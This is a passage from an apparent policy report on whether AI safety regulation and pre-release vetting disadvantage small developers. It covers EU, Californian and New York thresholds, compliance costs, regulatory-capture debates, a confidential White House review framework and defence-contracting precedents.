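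A private model could also help to build its successor, which would widen the developer's lead over smaller competitors. Another developer could still end that lead by releasing an equally capable model. But if the few companies at the frontier all held back for the same safety reasons, customers would have to wait for a developer that didn't share their concerns.

Outsiders would find such a lead much harder to measure. Mosk could study Glasswing because Anthropic announced the date and named its main partners, and AISI could compare models because it could test them. Anthropic said on 30 June that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, but that commitment might not cover a model it never meant to release.

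## Do AI safety laws weigh more on small developers?

A smaller developer could end the leading companies' advantage by training an equally good model and selling it to everyone. Safety laws could make that harder, because it would have to meet legal duties as well as pay for computing power. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws covering the most powerful models. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, while the EU's duties for model developers apply to firms of any size.

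### The EU's duties for models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Every developer of these models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, although many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

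The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable or widely used enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of models in this group must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

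Some small firms could cross these thresholds. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that generates text or images as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, which would cost about $140,000. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to both figures.

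The EU's maximum fine can take a larger share of a small developer's turnover than a large one's. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For one with a turnover of €10 million, it is €15 million, or 150% of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a small firm for a minor breach, but the firm's investors still have to consider a penalty that could close it.

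The Act caps small firms' fines under Article 99 at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. But *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, shows that this relief does not cover the fines for general-purpose models, which are in Article 101.

### Relief for small and mid-sized firms in the EU

Most of the Act's help for small firms concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended much of this help to small mid-caps, which are firms too large to meet the EU's definition of small or medium-sized (fewer than 250 employees) but with fewer than 750 employees. Both definitions also include financial limits. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

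Mid-caps can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and inspectors must accept it. They also get the lower cap on most fines. For a mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fine for breaking most high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €4.5 million. The Commission's AI Office may set up a regulatory sandbox, where firms test a system under supervision before selling it. If it does, it must give small firms and mid-caps priority. National governments have until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes.

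Small firms pay reduced fees for official assessments and can normally use sandboxes free of charge. The amendments did not extend either benefit to mid-caps. Small firms may also simplify parts of their quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. They lose this option if they have a "partner" or "linked" enterprise, so a start-up that sells a large stake to a technology company may no longer qualify.

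The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the relief for mid-caps is from rules that do not yet apply to anyone. The amendments did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, and they gave small developers of those models almost no relief.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on those with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law is meant to cover the largest developers while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

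A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers security for unreleased models, incident response and the risks of using a model inside the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

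New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The change matters most to a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, because it no longer counts as large, however dangerous its models are.

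| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Any size | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Any size; presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |
| SB 53, frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on incidents | No civil penalty under the law |
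| SB 53, large frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The above, plus a published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, large frontier developers | The same as SB 53's upper tier | Safety framework and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

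No federal law had replaced the state laws by early December. In June, Lori Trahan and her Republican House colleague Jay Obernolte published a draft of their bill, which would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher proposal from Senate negotiators in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state laws.

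The power to block a model could affect competition much more than a duty to publish documents would. Google can sell its existing products while it repairs a blocked model, but a start-up whose only model was blocked would have nothing to sell. A size threshold would exempt the start-up and leave large companies facing the delay, so the wording of the threshold could determine whether the law favoured large or small developers.

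### What compliance costs

The trade group Developers Alliance (2025) told the White House that small AI companies could not succeed under burdens "that only the largest companies can comply with," but it gave no cost figures. Its main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI, which covers firms that build or use AI for decisions about people. Such a law can apply to thousands of small businesses, whereas few companies of any size train models with 10²⁶ operations.

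The best-known cost estimate also concerns AI applications. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's draft AI Act, calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of its turnover, to bring a high-risk system to market. The same amount would be 0.004% of turnover for a €10 billion firm.

Nearly all of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch and running it for a year. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the underlying estimates for the Commission, replied that many firms already had such a system. The figure is probably too high for the Act as it now stands, which lets small firms simplify their quality management systems. It is also a poor guide to costs for developers of frontier models, who are likely to spend mainly on testing and security.

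Suppose that SB 53's upper tier costs each of those developers $5 million a year, enough for about 15 specialists and some outside testing. A developer just above the line, with revenue of $500 million, would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend 0.017%, based on the annualized revenue of $30 billion that Besanson cites for March. Even if Anthropic's bill were ten times as large because it releases more models, its share would be 0.17%. As with vetting, the fixed cost takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest firm that has to pay it.

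But 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep a company out of this market, since the training run that brought the developer under the law cost about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more worrying, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model that reaches it. If the EU's testing and security duties cost that start-up $2 million a year, it would spend 10% of its revenue on them.

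Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and the state checks them, an approach Ziosi (2026) calls "trust but verify". This probably costs established developers less, because several had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and employ the people who wrote them. A newcomer can borrow from those frameworks, but it still has to build the testing and security it commits to in its own. Ziosi also writes that it was still an open question in November how detailed the frameworks should be. Requiring much more detail would raise costs mainly for developers without a large safety staff.

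### Duties that arrive by contract

An exempt firm may still have to do much of the compliance work if its customers are not exempt. Under the EU Act, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component in it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply.

A ten-person company might supply a language model to a large maker of recruitment software. The large firm has to show how its product was tested, so it would ask the supplier for test results, known weaknesses and access for its engineers. If five customers sent different questionnaires, the supplier would have to answer them all. The summer amendments also let regulators fine companies that break this article, although its duties do not begin until December 2027.

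The same article helps small firms when they are the buyers. A start-up that builds recruitment software on a large developer's model would have little power on its own to make the developer explain how the model works, but the Act requires the two to have an agreement that provides for this. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights.

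American customers can ask for similar assurances even if no law requires them. A bank buying from a developer below the $500 million threshold may want to see a safety framework because the developer's larger competitors all have one. The exemption would then help the developer less in selling to big companies, which account for much of the revenue, than in selling to the public.

### Staying below the line

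A threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to stop growing, though in California modest growth could make up for the cost of crossing it. If compliance cost $5 million and the profit margin was 20%, a developer that crossed the state's $500 million revenue threshold would need $25 million of extra sales to cover that cost. That is 5% growth, which a successful AI start-up can achieve within weeks. The law applies based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that passes $500 million in March has until January to prepare. Splitting the business in two would not avoid the threshold, because California counts the revenue of affiliates.

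The EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is easier to avoid for developers who would exceed it only slightly. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut it by a tenth and probably lose little capability, while one planning five times the threshold would have to accept a much weaker model. Staying below the threshold does not guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can still designate the model.

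### Thresholds that age

Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* explains that the EU based its threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $14 million training run will cost $3.5 million after four years. The threshold would then cover developers with a quarter of the original budget, whose models might be unremarkable by that time.

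Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting a developer get the same capability from less computing power, so a dangerous model can fall below a threshold it would once have exceeded. Raising the threshold would relieve small firms but exempt more of these models. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

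As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but California's revenue test will keep them out of the upper tier until their sales exceed $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so its computing threshold will cover smaller and smaller firms unless the Commission raises it.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a measure that multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how widely it is deployed. Both are scored relative to the most extreme system in the industry, so a model's scores would change as that system changed. Suppose a large company and a start-up each train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and both models score 0.5 for independence. If the large company's model scores 0.8 for deployment and the start-up's scores 0.02, the results are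 4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁴, so the start-up would face much lighter requirements.

Mehta designed this scoring system for models that developers use internally, and the paper has no data on its cost. The score tracks risk better than revenue does, since a wealthy laboratory with few sales could still score high. But a start-up can check a fixed threshold before it begins training, whereas its score would depend on other companies' models and an official's judgement, and could rise suddenly if its product became popular.

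### Open-weight developers and firms that modify models

The EU exempts developers that publish their model's weights from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Managing that risk is harder for an open developer than for a closed one of the same size. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user and suspend accounts. An open developer can't do any of this for copies people have downloaded, so it has to do more of its testing and risk reduction before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

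Exempting open-weight developers altogether would help small firms that depend on their models, but the models that are hardest to recall would then face the fewest checks. Mehta would spare small and open-source projects heavy compliance requirements and put the greatest burden on laboratories whose failure would affect the whole industry. A large open-weight developer whose model is as capable as the closed ones would remain a difficult case.

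Either law places little burden on most firms that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 53 covers only developers that themselves use enough computing power to meet its threshold. A start-up that adapts a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might use 10²³, a thousandth as much, which is well below both thresholds. It could still take on duties because of how it uses the model, for example if it sells it as a tool for screening job applicants.

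### Do exemptions give newcomers an advantage?

Defenders of thresholds reply that such laws burden incumbents most, because only large companies have to obey them in full. The legal duties in California and New York do fall most heavily on large companies. But this gives exempt firms only a tiny advantage if compliance costs are close to those in the illustration above. A company that spends 0.017% of its revenue on compliance and passes on the full cost adds less than two cents to a $100 bill, which is too little to make customers switch suppliers.

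An exemption could matter more if a law delayed releases. If a large developer had to wait a month for approval, an exempt competitor with a similar model would have that month to win its customers. The competitor would most likely be a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, since few other small firms can afford to train such a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and report but not to wait for approval, so it gives newcomers little of this advantage. The Senate draft might give newcomers a larger advantage if it exempted them.

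Developers with revenue just above $500 million have the strongest complaint about the state laws. They have the same duties as Anthropic or Google but far less revenue to pay for them, while their smaller competitors escape most of the cost. In the EU, a start-up with almost no revenue can face the same duties as the largest developers once training its model takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

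## Do large AI companies use safety rules to keep rivals out?

The American state laws exempt most small developers, so they are poorly suited to keeping rivals out. Critics still accuse leading developers, especially Anthropic, of promoting safety rules for that purpose. Their accusation is about who shapes regulation and why, a question economists have debated for half a century.

### Theories of capture

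In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). A government can do things for firms that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping newcomers out of their market. Firms push harder for such rules than the public pushes back, because a few firms share the gain while everyone shares the cost. If a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and earns four firms $25 million each, any of the firms would be willing to pay for a lobbyist, but very few customers would write a letter to save $1.

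Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most laws aimed at particular technologies, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He draws on a 2025 paper in which Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture. Agencies know less about a new technology than the companies that build it, so they turn to those companies' experts for guidance. Metcalf and Dickinson give good reasons to expect capture, but those reasons could hold even if AI companies have not captured any rules so far.

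In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist, used the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South to explain why some rules attract such odd supporters. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it isn't a test of whether the rule is good. A Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness while enriching bootleggers, and a safety rule can likewise be good even if a company profits from it.

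Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to see capture everywhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book they edited in 2013, Carpenter set a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry intended this and did enough to have caused a good part of it.

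Carpenter and Moss also pointed out that an industry can capture regulation by weakening it. Stigler focused mostly on firms that want rules as a barrier to newcomers. A firm that would rather have no rules is also pursuing its own interest, though having no rules doesn't keep competitors out.

### The charge and the replies

The venture investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source projects could not challenge. That October, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. LeCun was then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models.

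David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. He wrote in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

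Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a statement supporting a national standard, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He pointed to the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. At least one venture investor, Reid Hoffman, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

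Amodei's argument about customers addresses only part of the accusation. Anthropic has a reason to protect start-ups that pay for Claude, but that reason doesn't apply to start-ups that train competing models.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's story is second-hand and would prove little about any particular rule even if it were true. Amodei's public answer is more useful, because outsiders can check it. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks replied that a regulatory agency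 for AI would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

Anthropic's record mostly supports Amodei. The transparency law it proposed in July 2025 would have applied only to developers with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has a higher revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. Neither makes developers wait for permission, so neither would have created the queue that Sacks describes.

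### What the companies asked for

The request that best fits Stigler's theory came from OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He added that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month. Two years later, Altman reversed OpenAI's position and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Congress never created the agency, so the proposal was at most an attempt at capture.

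Large developers have since disagreed about almost every serious proposal.

| Proposal | In favour | Against, or seeking lighter terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing of frontier models (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM opposed a new agency | Not adopted |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed by the governor |
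| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed; xAI signed the safety chapter only | Meta refused to sign | In use |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Law |

SB 1047 was the hardest test because it would have made developers liable for failing to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so nearly all start-ups were exempt. Large companies therefore could not have used it to burden most smaller rivals, and any that disliked regulation had good reason to oppose it. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. Meta objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models.

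Anthropic asked for changes before it would support the bill. It wanted to remove the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new agency. The legislature made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. A firm that wanted a regulator to protect it from rivals would be unlikely to oppose creating one. These requests do fit a milder kind of self-interest, in which a company prefers rules that match what it already does.

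In Europe, OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose models from counting as high-risk under the AI Act. Newcomers can also lobby if they have access to government. Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, worked with the French government later in the negotiations to weaken the duties on general-purpose models.

Some large companies have tried to weaken rules through trade policy. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren named Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google as funders of industry groups that wanted the US trade representative to treat foreign digital rules as trade barriers, according to The Next Web's *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*.

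Lobbying spending also suggests a push for weaker rules. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so they don't show how much was spent on AI safety laws.

Election money is easier to interpret because the groups that receive it state their aims. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, although OpenAI itself expressed support for the Act when the governor signed it. Meta set up its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February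 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Most of this money and effort went into blocking or softening safety rules. Whether that amounts to capture depends on what the public interest demands, which Carpenter requires anyone alleging capture to specify. If SB 1047 was a good bill, the lobbying against it looks like capture that succeeded in weakening regulation, but if it was a bad bill, the companies helped prevent a mistake. In either case, defeating the bill did not keep small developers out of the market.

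### The open-weight letter

In the 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 25 technology companies urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Mozilla and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, according to Rigsby in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*.

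The companies compared open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system on which much of the software industry was built. A business can run such a model on its own machines, adapt it with its own data and avoid paying for a frontier model to do routine work. The companies acknowledged that people can modify an open model after release to cause harm, but wanted the government to pursue people who do this instead of restricting the models. They also argued that openness helps researchers find weaknesses, and that depending on a few closed systems also carries security risks.

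Some of the largest companies in the industry were therefore asking for the policy that start-ups and independent researchers generally want. They also had commercial reasons, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out computers for running models. Yandle's theory fits this coalition about as well as it fits the supporters of safety laws, with Mozilla among the Baptists and NVIDIA among the bootleggers.

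The two missing signatures are weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic want open models restricted. OpenAI released its own open-weight models in 2025. Amodei said in August 2026 that he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. Whether such rules would leave that room depends largely on which duties he has in mind, since an open developer cannot police downloaded copies.

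### The confidential White House framework

In the spring of 2026 the White House was preparing an order that would have made developers submit new models for review 90 days before release. It withdrew the order on 21 May. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing*, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks had reportedly called to object, but the White House never confirmed this. The order that Trump signed on 2 June instead invited developers to give the government access for up to 30 days. It stated that it created no mandatory licensing, and gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for the reviews.

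The word "voluntary" soon became less accurate. Within weeks the government had suspended Anthropic's models and limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it approved. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the government was in effect licensing frontier models. AI companies had not campaigned for this. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken when it changed.

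In late July three of those companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed a draft of the new framework and submitted edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). A White House official said that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. On 3 August the administration announced that it had met its deadline, and the next day it privately went through the finished framework with companies.

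Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with "a variety of smaller companies", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's conversations. Both accounts can be true if a few small firms were invited and most were not. Firms that did not attend could not read the framework afterwards, because the White House had decided not to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios, 2026).

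People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which involves officials from several agencies, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and says nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) confirmed the exemption with three sources of their own in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

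These terms are hard to reconcile with the claim that incumbents wrote the rules to protect themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face a wait of up to a month before a launch, while developers of open models and of weaker closed models face none. If any company influenced the text, it may have been NVIDIA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before the meeting. But the administration was also worried about losing ground to Chinese open models, so officials may have wanted the exemption anyway.

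Secrecy creates a different problem, because a start-up with a strong closed model cannot tell whether the model counts as state of the art, how securely it must be stored, or what a review involves. Anthropic knows the answers and can plan its next launch around them. People in the industry told Semafor they worry that such a start-up may not volunteer for review (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Open-source developers are better off if they are exempt, as reported, but they have to rely on anonymous sources for that.

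On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed it, as did Public Citizen and Common Cause, which rarely agree with them about regulation. The signatories warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could influence market structure, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it.

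The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best reason for the secrecy, which is that an adversary might learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. This justifies hiding the tests, but it is a weaker reason to hide which models are covered, who reviews them and how long reviews take. Small developers need all of that information, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

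### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued four parts of the government on 1 September, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department. The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework only "very partly".

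Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies join the Gold Eagle programme, the documents naming "trusted partners", and the legal authority for these arrangements. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

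The government had to describe the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and expose confidential business information. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those arguments.

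In explaining why it withheld the 28 messages, the government said that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. AI developers probably supplied those lists. If so, the government chooses only among customers that OpenAI or Anthropic have put forward. A start-up with no relationship to either company might never come to an official's attention, even if officials have no bias against start-ups.

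Members of Congress have not got answers either. In August, five Democratic senators asked for the standards behind the reviews (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

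### Intent, expertise or accident

An AI company might benefit from a safety rule because it set out to exclude rivals, because officials relied on it for advice, or because the rule had an effect nobody intended. These causes need different remedies. Publishing lobbying contacts might expose a company's intent, but it would not help a start-up that officials forgot to consult.

There is little evidence that large AI companies support safety laws in order to keep rivals out. The closest examples are the licensing proposals OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023, but OpenAI's had a capability threshold, and neither proposal led to a law. Anthropic has backed exemptions for small developers and asked for lighter enforcement. No internal document has surfaced in which a large developer supports a safety rule because it would hurt a competitor. Among the companies' private restrictions, however, Anthropic's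 limits on using Fable to build AI models still look partly commercial.

Reliance on industry expertise is much better documented. Leach (2026), in *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and traced how they made some forms of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even un-American. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt. A senator who hears mainly from AI companies may simply come to see the subject as they do.

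Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on industry influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and 13 named direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Few seem to have been thinking of the barrier to newcomers that Stigler described.

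*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. According to a summary by the AI Accountability Lab, it found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. One example is the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act. The count shows that such influence is common and often visible to reporters, but it does not meet Carpenter's standard, because an article can describe a company's attempt to sway a rule without showing that the rule changed or that the change hurt the public.

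Reliance on expertise most plausibly helped incumbents with the White House framework. Officials needed advice from people who had built frontier models, and only a few companies employ them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore saw the draft early and could suggest security requirements that they already met. The same facts fit an unintended advantage almost as well. Officials who wanted to keep a security document secret would show it to as few companies as possible, starting with those whose models worried them most. Smaller developers would lose out even if the three companies had suggested nothing in their own favour.

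To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the late-July draft with the final text and see what the three companies' edits changed. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers the final framework but not the edits. Even if the group won its case and published all seven pages, outsiders would not know which sentences Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had asked for.

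## What happened to small firms when other industries were licensed or regulated for safety?

A safety rule can hurt small firms regardless of who wrote it or why. AI access restrictions are too new for multi-year studies of their effect on competition, but other industries have a much longer record. Rules that made newcomers spend heavily or wait years before their first sale often hurt them. The harm did not always last. In one European market, most of the measured effect disappeared within seven months, and in some markets approval helped newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them.

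### Security checks on defence suppliers

American defence contracting is the nearest precedent for vetted access, because a firm has to prove that it can protect sensitive information before the government will share any. Classified work requires a facility clearance, which a firm cannot apply for by itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor the firm and show that the work requires access. A start-up's most likely sponsor may be a large contractor it hopes to compete with.

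The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that 43% fewer small businesses won Defense Department contracts in 2020 than in 2011, even though the department's total spending with small businesses rose. Security clearance rules are a weak explanation for the decline, since they were already decades old when it began. Over the same years the government was combining purchases into larger contracts, which would shut out small firms even without security rules.

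Since 2017, Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow federal security standards in areas such as staff training, logins and monitoring. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in breach, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. From November 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an approved outside assessor to compete for a contract.

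Official estimates of what this requirement would cost a small firm differ almost sixfold. The Pentagon expected a first outside assessment to cost about $102,000, with $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to the firm's own preparation and paperwork. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) put the total at up to $593,800. Its figure includes security work, such as new systems, encryption and monitoring, which the Pentagon left out because contractors should have done it already. The SBA represents small firms and was arguing against the requirement, so its figure is best read as a high estimate.

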